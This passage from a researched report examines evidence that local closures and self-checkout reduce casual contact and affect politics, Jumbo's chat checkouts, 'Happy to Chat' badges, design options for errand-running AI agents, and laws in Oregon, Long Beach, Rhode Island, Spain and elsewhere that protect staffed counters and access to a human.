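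People in districts where community pubs closed faster were more likely to support UKIP. Bolet puts the difference at 4.3 percentage points, which is large given that the party's average support was about 5%. But she describes this as the effect of one more closure "relative to" the number of pubs in the district. It isn't clear how many actual closures that represents, though it is certainly not the effect of a single closure in a district with a hundred other pubs.

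The estimate is also less certain than the headline suggests. After Bolet adjusts for district characteristics such as unemployment and the share of older people, the estimate is about 1.8 times its standard error, a measure of how much it might vary by chance. Researchers usually require at least 1.96 to call a result statistically significant.

Fetzer, Edenhofer and Garg (2024), in *Local Decline and Populism*, used the same household survey but a stronger design. They had records of 83,000 high-street premises in 197 towns in England and Wales from 2009 to 2019, and tracked the same people's political support as the number of empty shops around them changed. When the share of empty premises rose by one percentage point, the chance that a person supported UKIP rose by 0.2 percentage points. At that rate, if the share of empty shops went from 10% to 15%, support would rise by about one point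 from its average of 5.3%. The result held in several checks, including leaving out one area at a time.

Similar findings come from elsewhere. *Spirited away* (Isaksson, 2024) analysed more than 50,000 Swedish permits to serve alcohol and found that a reduction in permits went with a 3.7% rise in support for the Sweden Democrats, a populist radical right party. A study of school closures, described in The Loop's *School and hospital closures increase support for right-wing populist parties*, found that support followed similar trends in affected and unaffected precincts until the schools closed, which makes it less likely that the parties were already gaining ground in the affected precincts for some other reason.

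There is much less research on bank branches and post offices. Goetz and Rupasingha note that people who work in economic development have long complained that a town loses civic capacity when its local bank closes, but that nobody had evaluated this systematically because social capital is so hard to measure. Bolet suggests studying post offices and independent shops next.

### Lost contact, or lost income and jobs?

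These studies would support the worry about AI agents only if the closures did harm by removing casual contact. A closed shop also puts people out of work, lowers the owner's income and makes a street look neglected.

The Walmart studies provide the least evidence about casual contact. A shopper who moves from a small shop to a Walmart still meets a cashier, though probably one she doesn't know. Goetz and Rupasingha emphasise the loss of community leaders. Small shops had hired local lawyers, accountants and bankers and advertised in the local newspaper. People in these trades often led the community, and many left when the shops closed. The researchers also mention that coffee shops may lose customers and people may have fewer chances to talk, but they did not measure this.

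AI agents could also weaken civic life without replacing any conversations. If they buy mostly from national websites, local shops may lose business, and a town may then lose the accountant who served those shops and ran the school fair.

Bolet tries to isolate the social role of community pubs by comparing them with other pubs. Closures of chain pubs, city-centre pubs and gastropubs had no statistically significant effect on support for UKIP, which counts against a purely economic explanation, since those pubs employ people too. But the estimate for gastropubs is also about 1.8 standard errors from zero, in the opposite direction. If the community-pub result is accepted as evidence of an effect, the gastropub result should be too, and it would mean that closing gastropubs reduced support for UKIP. It is hard to see why losing a place to meet would do that. Gastropubs may close in areas where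 other things are changing.

Another of Bolet's checks compares each district's UKIP vote in the 2014 European election with its community-pub closures from 2011 to 2016, but pubs that closed after the election can't have influenced the vote. The correlation it found may partly reflect long-term decline that both closed pubs and increased support for UKIP. The link between closures and UKIP support was also stronger where unemployment was higher.

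Even if Bolet is right, a pub provides a different kind of contact from an errand. She argues that community pubs matter because white working-class regulars meet there and see their own way of life reflected, so when one closes they lose company and also take the closure as a sign that their group is in decline. A barmaid in East London, whom Bolet quotes from another researcher's fieldwork, said of her pub, "We don't really get any strangers in here". People go there to spend an evening with acquaintances, which an agent cannot do for them.

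The effect that Fetzer and colleagues found probably isn't just about lost wages. It held when they left out retail workers, who had the most to lose from a shop closing. Empty shops also had no significant link with people's worries about their jobs or finances, though these estimates are imprecise. The researchers suggest that empty shops make people think that mainstream politicians have abandoned the area or that public services are failing. People could come to think this just from seeing the empty shops, even if they had never spoken to a shopkeeper.

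The school study gives a similar explanation. Residents of outlying areas often feel shut out of decisions, and the closure of their school confirms that feeling. If this is why closures affect politics, a street full of empty shops would have the same effect whether the shops had used machines or staff who chatted with customers.

Self-checkout would make a cleaner test than shop closures, because customers lose contact with cashiers while the shop stays open and the street looks the same. Comparing trust or voter turnout between neighbourhoods whose supermarkets installed the machines early and those whose supermarkets installed them late would come much closer to measuring what casual contact does for civic life. Job losses would still complicate the comparison, though less than when a whole shop closes.

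Jacobs noticed another effect of having no shops, which these studies can't detect because they don't record who meets whom. A street in Baltimore had a pleasant new pavement park but nowhere to buy coffee, use a telephone or get warm. Mothers who brought their children there had to go into residents' homes, and the residents became choosy about whom they let in, snubbing mothers of a different income, colour or education. Penny Kostritsky, who lived there, thought that a couple of shops would make people behave better "because everybody would have a right to be here".

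The mothers in Baltimore found other company, but with people like themselves. This suggests that *r*, the share of lost contacts that people replace, can be high even while contact between different groups disappears. Jacobs saw the political harm in Chatham Village, a planned colony of mostly professional families in Pittsburgh. The families had enough influence to help solve problems at the elementary school, where most of the pupils were their own children. They felt helpless to improve the junior high school, which also took children from other neighbourhoods whose parents they had never met. Some families moved away when their children reached that age, and others paid for private schools.

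The effect on voting is less clear. If casual contact keeps people involved in public life, turnout should fall when that contact declines. Goetz and Rupasingha found lower turnout where Walmart had opened. But Fetzer and colleagues found no robust link between empty shops and people's inclination to vote, and Bolet found none between pub closures and abstention, though she had abstention data from only one survey wave. These two British studies suggest that people who lost their pubs and shops remained about as likely to vote, and that some of them switched to UKIP.

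## Shops and software designed to keep human contact

In the summer of 2019, when checkouts were mostly getting faster, the Dutch supermarket chain Jumbo opened a deliberately slow one in Vlijmen, a town in the south of the Netherlands. Jumbo calls it the Kletskassa, or chat checkout, and supermarkets elsewhere have since tried similar tills. Designers of AI agents could make comparable choices, though so far they have mostly aimed to save users time.

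### Chat checkouts

Colette Cloosterman-van Eerd, the Jumbo executive who started the Kletskassa, described it as a till for people who are in less of a hurry and may want a chat (RetailDetail). The cashier scans the shopping and takes payment as usual, but more slowly. Customers of any age can join the queue, and each store decides when to open the till, according to Retail Insight Network.

The Vlijmen store also hosted a coffee corner run by a local project that introduces lonely older people to volunteers, who chat with them or help with shopping and odd jobs. A customer who meets the same volunteer there each week may get to know them, which seldom happens in a few minutes at a till.

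Jumbo seems to staff the tills with cashiers who want the work. Its head of communications says that enthusiastic colleagues matter most, and Anita Ouwerkerk, a cashier who appears in Zeit Online's *Plaudern im Supermarkt* (2023), likes being there. Using willing cashiers avoids much of the strain that Grandey's team associated with compulsory friendliness. The company has also written a handbook to help staff notice when a customer may be isolated.

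The tills spread more slowly than Jumbo planned. In September 2021 it meant to add another 200 within a year, mainly in areas where loneliness was a problem, according to DutchNews' *Jumbo opens ‘chat checkouts’ to combat loneliness among the elderly* (2021). In January 2023, De Eerstelijns' *Kletskassa* (2023), an article in a Dutch healthcare magazine, still gave 200 as the target for the year ahead. By early 2026 more than 200 stores had one, which is roughly three in ten, as Jumbo's *Tariefkaart* (2026), a price list for advertisers, puts the chain at more than 700 stores. RetailDetail reports that Jumbo has opened some in Belgium too.

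An Edeka supermarket in Memmingen, Bavaria, ran a chat till for 12 weeks, from nine to eleven on four mornings a week, according to The Local. In Basel, the health association Gsünder Basel began a chat till pilot in October 2022 at a Migros supermarket and at a pharmacy, whose counter people can skip if an AI agent handles their prescriptions. About 20 trained volunteers took turns there, for three hours twice a week at each site (Naef, 2022, *Pilotprojekt Plauderkasse*). They had around 500 conversations in the first two months, or a little under five an hour.

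### Does a chat till make anyone less lonely?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the Kletskassa's effect on loneliness. Jumbo calls it a great success, but the evidence it offers is that customers like it and stores keep it, and people can enjoy a chat without becoming less lonely. Migros' *Checkout Chat* (2025) reports that a review at the end of the Basel pilot showed strong demand, which led to a third site in 2025. Migros gives no figure for loneliness either.

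Earlier attempts to reduce loneliness are a reason for caution. Most programmes for lonely older people have had little effect, according to a review by Bouwman and van Tilburg (2020) in *Naar een gerichtere aanpak van eenzaamheid*. When the chat checkout was new, RetailWire's *Can grocery shopping make people less lonely?* also raised doubts that it would reduce social isolation much.

A chat till may also add few conversations if it mainly attracts people who already chat with shop staff. One elderly shopper quoted by De Eerstelijns uses a different supermarket chain, where a member of staff offers an arm and walks along to find whatever is missing from the list. The shopper says this help, which doesn't depend on a special till, really brightens the day. Someone like this would gain little by switching to a chat checkout. A shop could even open one chat till and replace the rest with machines,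 which would leave its customers with fewer conversations than before.

A good test would need many people. Huxhold reaches this conclusion in *Einsamkeit im Alter begegnen* after evaluating a German telephone line for lonely older people, and adds that recruiting lonely participants takes a long time. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. If a chat till reduced its users' loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, the same reduction as after two weeks without AI assistants in Zhao's experiment, a study would need about 1,600 people per group.

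Surveying every customer would make this much harder. If only one in ten used the till, the average effect across all customers would be 0.01, and the study would need 160,000 people per group. Researchers would do better to find lonely customers and invite a random half of them to use the till. They can't just compare stores with and without chat tills, because Jumbo started in lonely areas, so customers of stores with the tills would probably be lonelier than other customers even if the tills helped.

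### A badge that invites conversation

A "Happy to Chat" badge costs less than a till, and people can wear it anywhere. *The Nudge Effect of “Happy to Chat” Badges* (2026) tests whether the badge changes how people react to a stranger wearing it. In late 2023 the polling company YouGov showed each of 1,738 adults in England one picture of a stranger on a high street. The AI-generated pictures showed an older or middle-aged man or woman with the "Happy to Chat" badge, a badge with only a smiling face, or no badge. Participants then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5. For the last two, they imagined seeing the person in a safe, bright shopping centre when they had time to spare.

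| Question | "Happy to Chat" badge | Smile only | No badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person look friendly? | 3.90 | 3.86 | 3.78 |
| Does this person look trustworthy? | 3.57 | 3.49 | 3.45 |
| Is this person interested in a chat? | 3.84 | 3.50 | 3.44 |
| Would you smile, nod or make eye contact? | 3.73 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| Would you chat with this person, if older? | 2.99 | 2.89 | 3.09 |
| Would you chat with this person, if middle-aged? | 2.72 | 2.71 | 2.59 |

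The differences between the badge and no badge are statistically significant in the first four rows. The largest is for interest in a chat, as expected, because the badge announces that interest. The differences in friendliness and trustworthiness are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The badge did not significantly change whether participants would start a conversation.

This fits the London train study, in which commuters were put off mainly by having to start a conversation. Knowing that the other person is willing to talk should remove one worry, but someone still has to speak first, which the cashier can do at a chat checkout.

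The badge also made the least difference for older people, the group at which most campaigns against loneliness are aimed. Participants were already fairly willing to smile or nod at an older stranger, and the badge raised their willingness only from 3.81 to 3.91, which was not statistically significant. For a middle-aged stranger, it rose from 3.25 to 3.55. The researchers still recommend the badge for older people too.

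All of these answers were about a picture. The researchers point out that people don't always do what they say they would, and that the strangers were all white and rather attractive. The study also didn't examine the badge wearers, who may feel freer to start a conversation and might then get a warmer response.

### Five choices for an agent's designers

Tills and badges help only people who leave the house, and an agent can remove the reason to go. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* argues that AI is too useful for giving it up to be a practical remedy, and calls for assistants that "proactively support social interaction". It proposes judging assistants partly by whether they give people more or fewer opportunities to connect and work together. It doesn't specify which features would achieve this, and its experiment couldn't identify them because it compared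 having AI with not having it.

Five features would be fairly simple to build.

| What the agent does | Whom the user might still meet | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Offers collection at a counter as well as delivery | Pharmacist, cashier, people in the queue | None |
| Answers a question, then names a local person who knows more | Colleague, neighbour, shop assistant | LinkedIn's experiments with suggested connections |
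| Asks before replacing a call to someone the user knows | Dentist's receptionist, plumber | Studies of advice services that keep a human in reserve |
| Leaves alone any errand the user has reserved | Whoever she chooses | None |
| Reports contacts removed as well as minutes saved | Anyone, if she changes her habits | None |

There seems to be no published trial of any of these in an agent that runs errands, so their effects are guesswork.

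When the patient from the first example needs more blood-pressure tablets, an agent could renew the prescription and ask whether she would like to collect them on Tuesday or have them delivered. If she collects them, she would still see the pharmacist, the cashier and perhaps the man from her street, but not the receptionist. Her choice would depend a lot on which option the agent lists first or selects in advance. The agent would also need to know whether the pharmacy hands over tablets in person, since with a collection locker she would still make the walk but wouldn't talk to the staff.

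Recommending a particular person is harder, because the agent has to know who knows what, and that person should have agreed to be named. If every agent in a town recommended the same helpful plumber, he would soon get more calls than he could answer. An agent could also pass on its findings with the question, since office workers in Chow's experiment were more willing to consult a colleague who could see their exchange with the AI. But no real colleague in that experiment had to find time to reply.

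An agent that asks before replacing a familiar call needs a rule for what counts as familiar. If it asked about any number the user had rung three times in a year, it would ask about her dentist, but also about her bank's call centre, where a different person answers each time. A better rule would depend on who answers, so the agent would have to keep a record of her acquaintances.

Reserved errands need no such record, because the user tells the agent once that she buys her own bread and phones her own dentist. This would suit people like the autistic adults who were glad to lose some contacts in lockdown but missed others. But people can reserve only the contacts they already know they value, and few would think to list the neighbour in the queue.

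An agent could send its user a weekly report of the human contacts it removed. For Anna and Ben, the invented pair who each gave an agent five errands, Anna's report would show two contacts removed and Ben's would show five, beside similar figures for minutes saved. The agent can't observe what they would have done without it, so it would have to ask at the start how they usually ran each errand. A count would also treat an argument with an airline and a chat with a pharmacist as equal. A list of the places a user no longer visits might be more informative.

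### Why agents don't do this already

Companies tend to align AI systems with what people want by training them on people's ratings of individual answers. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that this favours whatever satisfies users immediately and misses harms that build up over months, including weaker ties between people. For example, a user who rates her agent a minute after it orders her medicine can judge its speed, but not whether she will miss the pharmacist months later.

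The researchers, who all work at Google, compare this with the systems that recommend videos and posts. The makers of those systems first optimised them for clicks and later for how long people kept using the service, but neither measure showed whether users were better off. Agent designers could repeat this mistake by assuming that loyal users are happy.

Better measures are hard to get. Diaries and repeated surveys can follow people for months, but they are slow and expensive, and users' lives change for many reasons other than the AI. Denton and colleagues argue for a research programme and have no experiment of their own. They also write mainly about chatbots, though the problem with instant ratings seems at least as serious for an agent sold mainly on saving time.

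### When a human in reserve helps, and when it backfires

Some firms have their own reasons to keep people involved. *Should service firms introduce algorithmic advice to their existing customers?* (von Walter, Wentzel and Raff, 2023) reports six studies on what happens when firms such as banks and insurers give customers advice from software instead of from a person. The results depended on whether customers had what psychologists call a communal relationship with the firm or an exchange relationship. In a communal relationship, each side expects the other to care about its welfare, as when a customer is on friendly terms with her bank. In an exchange relationship, each side expects a fair return and little else.

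Customers in communal relationships were more reluctant to take advice from software, even when it cost less. Offering it to them could also harm the relationship, but it did not harm relationships with exchange customers. Von Walter and colleagues attribute the difference to social support. Besides providing information, a human adviser pays attention to people, which makes them feel looked after.

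As a remedy, the researchers then tried telling customers that they could ask for a human adviser if they needed one. This prevented the damage in communal relationships but backfired in exchange relationships. The researchers had predicted this because exchange customers keep track of what each side gives, so an unexpected extra can make them feel unpleasantly indebted.

This favours agents that ask users whether they want to make certain calls themselves and handle the rest without asking. A user might welcome the question "Would you rather ring Dr Patel's office yourself?" but find the same question about her electricity supplier irritating. The evidence is indirect, however, because these firms were replacing their own advisers, whereas an agent works for the customer.

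The option to speak to a person is meant to work even for customers who never use it, because knowing that help is available can be enough to make people feel supported. A bank could therefore keep its customers' loyalty while almost nobody spoke to its staff, and both customers and advisers would miss out on conversation. Amazon's promise of a pharmacist at any hour could work the same way.

### AI that brings people together

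AI can also help people talk to one another without taking anyone's place in the conversation. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which it improved online political conversations, helped people find common ground in deliberations, and made messages between peers in a mental health support service more empathic.

But the people in these experiments were already in a conversation or had signed up for one, so the results can't show whether an agent can get someone who would have stayed at home to talk to her neighbour. Another trial tested AI as a "cybernetic teammate", and a system that replaces a colleague might reduce contact between colleagues.

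LinkedIn's connection suggestions, which created acquaintances that led to jobs, are still the clearest case among products already in use. Desai's agent, which finds plays for her to see with her husband or friends, is another, though it mostly gives her more time with strong ties. An agent could do something similar for weak ties by matching two neighbours who both want a lift to the same clinic, but it would need permission from both to compare their plans.

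### Objections to designing for contact

An agent that steers its user towards the counter assumes that talking to staff is good for her. She may have reasons to avoid it, for example if she uses a wheelchair, has two small children with her or is buying a pregnancy test. Denton and colleagues accept that looking beyond users' immediate preferences risks making such assumptions, since cultures differ on what a good life involves.

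One defence of steering people towards human contact is that they misjudge what they will enjoy, as Epley's Chicago commuters did. But the London commuters were roughly right, so an agent can't assume that its user is wrong. Letting the user choose which errands to do herself avoids most of this problem. Making in-store collection the default doesn't, but a designer has to set some default, and home delivery is also a choice made on her behalf.

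Another argument for limiting delegation is that her choice affects other people, like the 79 customers in the invented shop who lost their counter because others had delegated. This argument is stronger than the one based on her own good, but it is hard to reconcile with the loyalty that Pattison and colleagues want agents to owe their users. A loyal agent can hardly send its user out in the rain to keep the pharmacy open for her neighbours unless she has asked it to.

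Extra questions also take up time that agents are supposed to save. An agent that asked before each of five errands a week would ask 260 questions a year, and most people would presumably start pressing the same button without reading the question. Asking once for each kind of errand would be less tiresome, though the answers might go out of date.

Staff time also costs money. If a chat adds two minutes to a transaction and the cashier earns $15 an hour, it costs the shop 50 cents, a third of the $1.50 that the hypothetical counter earned from each customer. The cost is close to zero when the cashier would otherwise be idle, so a till like the one in Memmingen, open for two hours on weekday mornings, could be cheap if those hours were slow.

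A supermarket can recover some of this if people come back for the human service, as many in Opinium's survey said they would. An agent's maker gets nothing when its user talks to a pharmacist. If the company also sells and delivers the tablets, as Amazon does, it would lose a sale by recommending another pharmacy's counter.

The Basel pilot depended on outside money from a charitable foundation and the canton's health department, and volunteers talked with customers at the tills. According to a paper of the canton's parliament, the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, such projects cost little for what they achieve, and the main expenses are coordinating, training and supporting the volunteers and evaluating the results.

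## Laws that protect staffed counters and human service

The canton of Basel helped pay for conversations at the till. Governments elsewhere have mostly regulated companies instead, for instance by setting staffing levels for self-checkout or giving callers a right to speak to a person. Some of these rules probably preserve casual contact, though lawmakers usually had other aims.

| Rule | What it requires | Whom it binds | Main stated purpose | Status in December 2026 |
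|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon ballot initiative | At most two self-checkouts in use per store | Grocery stores | Jobs, social isolation, access | Never reached the ballot |
| Long Beach ordinance | One employee watching every three machines | Drug stores and larger food stores | Preventing theft | In force |
| Rhode Island law | One staffed till for every three machines | Grocery stores with self-checkout | Jobs, service for customers | Starts 1 January 2027 |
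| Spain's customer service law | A person on request | Utilities, transport and other basic services; large companies | Better handling of complaints | Companies must comply by 28 December |
| Catalan rule on appointments | No compulsory appointments at public offices | Public authorities | Better in-person service | Enacted 2025 |
| UK access-to-cash rules | Filling gaps in local cash services | Large banks and building societies | Access to cash | In force |
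| Geneva and Neuchâtel constitutions | A right to live offline | Mainly public authorities | Protecting people's "digital integrity" | In force |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Limits on manipulative design, among much else | Businesses selling to consumers | Fair commercial practices | Proposal |

### Oregon's attempt to cap the machines

The most direct attempt to protect casual contact by law never reached a vote. In July 2019 Tom Chamberlain, president of the Oregon AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, filed an initiative to limit grocery stores to operating two self-checkout machines at a time. According to Reason's *Don't Hate Me Because I Bag My Own Groceries*, its text called the grocery store many people's "primary place of social connection and sense of community" and argued that self-checkout harms health by adding to social isolation. It also attributed job losses to the machines.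 Another passage, quoted in the Portland Mercury, argued that older and disabled customers often lack the confidence or ability to use the machines.

The union federation behind Oregon's 2020 initiative to limit grocery self-checkout machines would want more cashiers whether or not customers were lonely, and no one had measured self-checkout's effect on loneliness to support the claim that the machines isolate people. Voters might not have noticed that claim, because the Oregon Secretary of State's *2020 Initiative Petition #41 Certified Ballot Title* (2019) mentions the limit on machines, the penalties and lawsuits over retaliation, but not isolation. The campaign needed 112,020 valid signatures by 2 July 2020. It had gathered about 1,500 to start the process, but the sponsors never submitted the rest, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Limits on Grocery Store Self-Checkout Machines Initiative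 (2020)*.

The magazine Reason objected that stores with self-checkout still have cashiers for people who enjoy small talk, so the measure would mainly have restricted shoppers who find company elsewhere. That is a good objection if the store keeps enough tills open, but with one cashier and a queue of fifteen, someone who would like a chat may use the machine anyway. A rule could guarantee a cashier without limiting the number of machines, which is roughly what Rhode Island has since done.

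### Long Beach's rule against theft

Long Beach, California, was the first American city to regulate self-checkout, according to LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation*. Its ordinance, which took effect in September 2025, covers drug stores and food stores of more than 15,000 square feet (about 1,400 square metres), as well as very large general stores that sell some groceries (Cal Peculiarities, 2025). Stores must have at least one employee supervising every three self-checkout machines, and customers may take no more than 15 items through them.

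The staffing rule's stated purpose is to reduce theft and keep people safe. Before the vote, the city manager warned in a memo, Modica's *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (2025), that if the grocers sued, the city would have to show a reasonable factual connection between the rule and public safety. Staff had no local data on theft at self-checkouts, and reported petty theft was down 11.1% from the year before. The test may not be very demanding, since the city had already won under it when grocers challenged a rule on extra pay for shop workers during the pandemic. But a city that wanted to protect casual contact would presumably need some facts too, and so far there are few.

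In a passage on the harm done when stores close, the memo lists community gathering places among the things that grocery stores provide. This was a reason for caution about the ordinance, because a closure removes all of a store's tills.

*Why self-checkout lanes have been closing* (Donegan, 2026) summarises a second city memo, from August 2026, which seems to be the only evaluation of any of these American rules. The city surveyed 13 general managers and company representatives from affected stores. Ten reported closing their self-checkout lanes completely, and the other three reported restricting them. The managers complained of complicated rules and longer queues, and some retailers said the rule is now a factor in whether they open more stores in the city. Labour representatives said the ordinance had lightened their members' workload and improved service.

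A rule about theft may therefore have sent thousands of shoppers back to cashiers. In a hypothetical store with 1,000 customers a day, 400 of whom use self-checkout machines, closing the machines adds 400 exchanges with a cashier each day if everyone keeps coming. If 100 customers switch to delivery because of the queue, the gain falls to 300, and those 100 people are also no longer in the aisles or on the street outside.

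Nobody counted conversations in Long Beach or asked customers whether they felt less lonely. The managers had reason to call the ordinance a nuisance, and the unions had reason to praise it. A cashier with a long queue also has little time to chat. Customers who prefer a machine when buying a pregnancy test or condoms have lost that option in most of the surveyed stores.

According to Rosenquist and Stilley's *From Long Beach to Providence* (2026), the nearby cities of Costa Mesa and Santa Ana have since adopted nearly identical ordinances, which also require at least one staffed till. Costa Mesa's council has promised to review the effects in 2027 (City of Costa Mesa, *Self-Checkout Ordinance*, 2026).

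### Rhode Island's cashiers

The Rhode Island General Assembly passed the first statewide rule, the *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026), in June, and it takes effect on 1 January. The act requires a grocery store to run at least one staffed till for every three self-checkouts in operation. The extra employee has to scan, bag and take payment, whereas the Long Beach ordinance mainly requires someone to watch the machines.

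A store running six machines will need two cashiers, or it can switch off three machines and keep one cashier. The ratio doesn't apply before 8 a.m., after 8 p.m., or during emergencies and severe weather.

A first violation brings only a warning. After that, the fine for each day is four hours' pay at the store's highest hourly rate for clerks, up to $500. If that rate were $20, the fine would be $80, while staffing one more till for the twelve hours covered by the ratio would cost $240. A store could therefore save money by breaking the rule, at least until 30 days after it receives notice of a violation, when continued non-compliance falls under the state's law on deceptive trade practices.

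In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026), the sponsors mostly cited cashiers' hours and pay and older customers' difficulty with the machines. Representative Megan Cotter came closest to an argument about social ties when she said that many people still want to check out "with a real human being", but she was defending customers' choice and didn't claim that using a cashier makes anyone less lonely.

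Researchers could survey shoppers before and after the start date, which studies of self-checkout have not done. Shoppers just across the border in Massachusetts, where a similar bill was still pending in July, could be the comparison group. Comparing the two states would understate the law's effect if many Rhode Island stores already meet the ratio or have hired cashiers early, so the researchers should also count open tills.

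Rosenquist and Stilley report that bills were also pending in July in California, Ohio, New York City and Anaheim. Similar bills in Connecticut and Washington state died when their legislatures adjourned.

### A right to speak to a person

Spain has gone furthest in giving customers a person to talk to. Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Ley 10/2025* (2025) bars companies from using answering machines or similar systems as their only customer service. Callers and chatbot users must be able to ask for a person from the main menu and at any later point. That person must reply in real time and identify themselves at the start. Companies must answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average, and may not hang up on callers because they have waited too long.

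The law covers water, gas and electricity, passenger transport, post, telecoms and finance, though rules specific to telecoms and finance take precedence. It also applies to any other company that sells to consumers and, in the previous year, had at least 250 workers, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. According to its preamble, consumer authorities receive many complaints that better customer service would have resolved. The law was written with the expectation that companies will use AI, and it requires only that customers be able to reach a person instead.

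The law mostly protects calls to large firms' call centres, which do little for neighbourhood ties. A dentist with eight staff can have an AI receptionist answer the phone without falling under the law, even though callers there are likely to know the person who would otherwise answer.

A covered company's stores, including franchises, must accept complaints at the counter. But a company with a free central complaints service can instead give customers access to that service from the store, so a customer who wants to talk to the assistant may have to complain by phone.

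It is too early to evaluate the law, because companies have until 28 December to adapt. The law requires them to measure the quality of their service, usually every year, and to publish the results with an outside audit. Those figures should show how quickly callers get through, but they may not show whether callers feel better for having spoken to someone. That benefit may not matter to a person calling to get their electricity restored.

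Across the European Union, companies can't make a chatbot the only way to contact them, but consumers had no general right to demand a person when Inside Privacy reviewed the rules, before the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the proposal responds to unfair commercial practices, which can harm people's economic interests and their mental and physical wellbeing. It would replace an existing directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and a companion directive would amend other consumer rules. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

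*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Counting lost time as harm makes sense when someone spends an hour trying to cancel a subscription, but applied to errands, it would treat time in a pharmacy queue entirely as a loss and give no value to a chat with a neighbour there.

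The American proposal, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, is meant to protect jobs. Two senators introduced it in July 2025. It would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI or a call centre abroad, and to transfer them to a person in the United States if they ask. It would also penalise firms that move call centres overseas. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January.

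### Counters in public offices and banks

Catalonia's law on public administration now provides that citizens never have to book an appointment, and that offices may offer appointments only to improve in-person service (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). This comes closer to protecting casual contact, because people who walk in may wait beside others and don't need a website or an agent to reach the counter. However, the law is meant to improve administration, and people may prefer to socialise in places other than waiting rooms.

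Two Swiss cantons have put a right to live offline into their constitutions, Geneva after a vote in 2023 and Neuchâtel after one in 2024. The right mainly concerns dealings with the state and is part of a broader right to "digital integrity", which also covers the misuse of personal data. It should help people who can't or won't use a screen, but it doesn't seem to guarantee them a conversation with staff, because an authority could presumably comply by offering paper forms by post.

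The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the financial regulator the power to protect access to cash. Since September 2024, large banks and building societies have had to assess gaps in local cash services and fill significant ones. They can do this with a cash machine, which involves no human contact, or with a banking hub. A hub has a counter where customers of any major bank can pay in and withdraw money, and staff from different banks work there on different days.

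A customer who visits a banking hub every Tuesday may get to know the person from her bank, so a hub can sustain the repeated contact that turns strangers into acquaintances. However, the rules don't stop banks from closing branches. If a town's last few branches close and one hub replaces them, the town has fewer counters than before, though the hub's counter may be busier.

### Loneliness programmes and shared places

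Public programmes on loneliness treat human contact as valuable in itself, but they have given little attention to machines at the counter. The World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection published its report, *From loneliness to social connection*, in June 2025 and estimated that one in six people worldwide is lonely. WHO's announcement of the report lists digital technologies among the causes of loneliness, citing excessive screen time and bad experiences online, especially for young people, but it doesn't mention self-checkout or AI agents. It suggests stronger "social infrastructure", such as parks, libraries and cafés, as one remedy.

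England's 2018 loneliness strategy included a scheme in which postal workers in Liverpool, New Malden and Whitby would check on isolated people during their normal rounds. The scheme adds a social purpose to an existing visit, which is the reverse of delegating an errand to an agent, and it only works while a postal worker is on the round. The strategy also set aside up to £1.8 million for community spaces such as cafés and gardens.

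Another English law protects places because people meet there. Under the Localism Act 2011, a local group can ask the council to list a building, such as a pub or a village shop, if its main use serves the "social wellbeing or social interests" of the community. If the owner then decides to sell, the group can delay the sale for up to six months while it raises money for a bid. The owner can still sell to someone else, and the law does little for a shop that stops being worth running. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to give such groups first refusal.

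Funding places like village shops and cafés seems more promising for maintaining acquaintances than a right to a human on the phone, because people return to these places and see the same faces. A call centre operator can help a lonely caller for ten minutes, but the two won't run into each other afterwards. The studies of local closures can't separate the effect of losing company from the other effects of a closure, though, so the case for this funding depends more on plausible reasoning than on measured results.

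### The case against

The simplest objection is the cost. If the extra till in Rhode Island costs $240 a day and the store has 1,000 customers, it adds 24 cents to the average visit, including for people who never use a cashier. *California grocery prices could rise if this self-checkout bill passes, grocers argue*, in Piedmont Exedra, reports that the state's grocers have made this argument against a bill that would require at least one staffed lane. The cost per customer would be highest in small shops with few customers, which are often the ones where staff know people by name. Few people now want to go back to groceries where clerks fetched goods from the shelves, and according to the magazine Reason, the switch to self-service eliminated some jobs but saved time and money.

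These laws also cost governments money to enforce. Long Beach's staff estimated that enforcing the ordinance would take three to five more employees and up to $1 million, so they urged the council to let people sue instead. Donegan lists the threat of lawsuits among retailers' current complaints.

These laws can also make shopping less convenient. A Piedmont Exedra article opens with a shopper who uses self-checkout at the end of a long day to avoid talking to anyone. If a rule slows shopping down, some customers like her may switch to home delivery, whether or not an AI agent places the order, which would remove contact the rule was meant to keep.

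Some people need the automation, such as the autistic adults in Pellicano and Heyworth's interviews who found small talk exhausting. A deaf customer may prefer a screen to a cashier, and an agent that does the shopping may let someone who can't leave home manage without depending on a relative. Rules that give customers a person on request do these people little harm, since nobody has to ask. Spain's law also requires text messaging or sign-language video for customers with hearing loss who use the phone service. A cap on machines, or a rule so awkward that stores stop using them, takes the option away from everyone.

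This distinction also weakens the request model as a way of protecting casual contact, because the model preserves only the conversations that people ask for.

### What no rule covers yet

None of these rules deals with a transaction in which software acts for both sides. Spanish law, for example, sets out in detail who must answer a customer's call but makes no provision for a caller that isn't human. If a customer's agent phones to question an electricity bill and settles the matter with the company's chatbot, the company has complied as long as the chatbot offered a person, which the agent had no reason to accept. If the agent did ask for a person, the company would presumably put an operator on the line, who would then spend ten minutes talking to software.

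The EU proposal addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it is still unclear whether the proposal would protect consumers well in that respect. But even if an agent were honest, loyal and easy to cancel, its user would still stop seeing the pharmacist.

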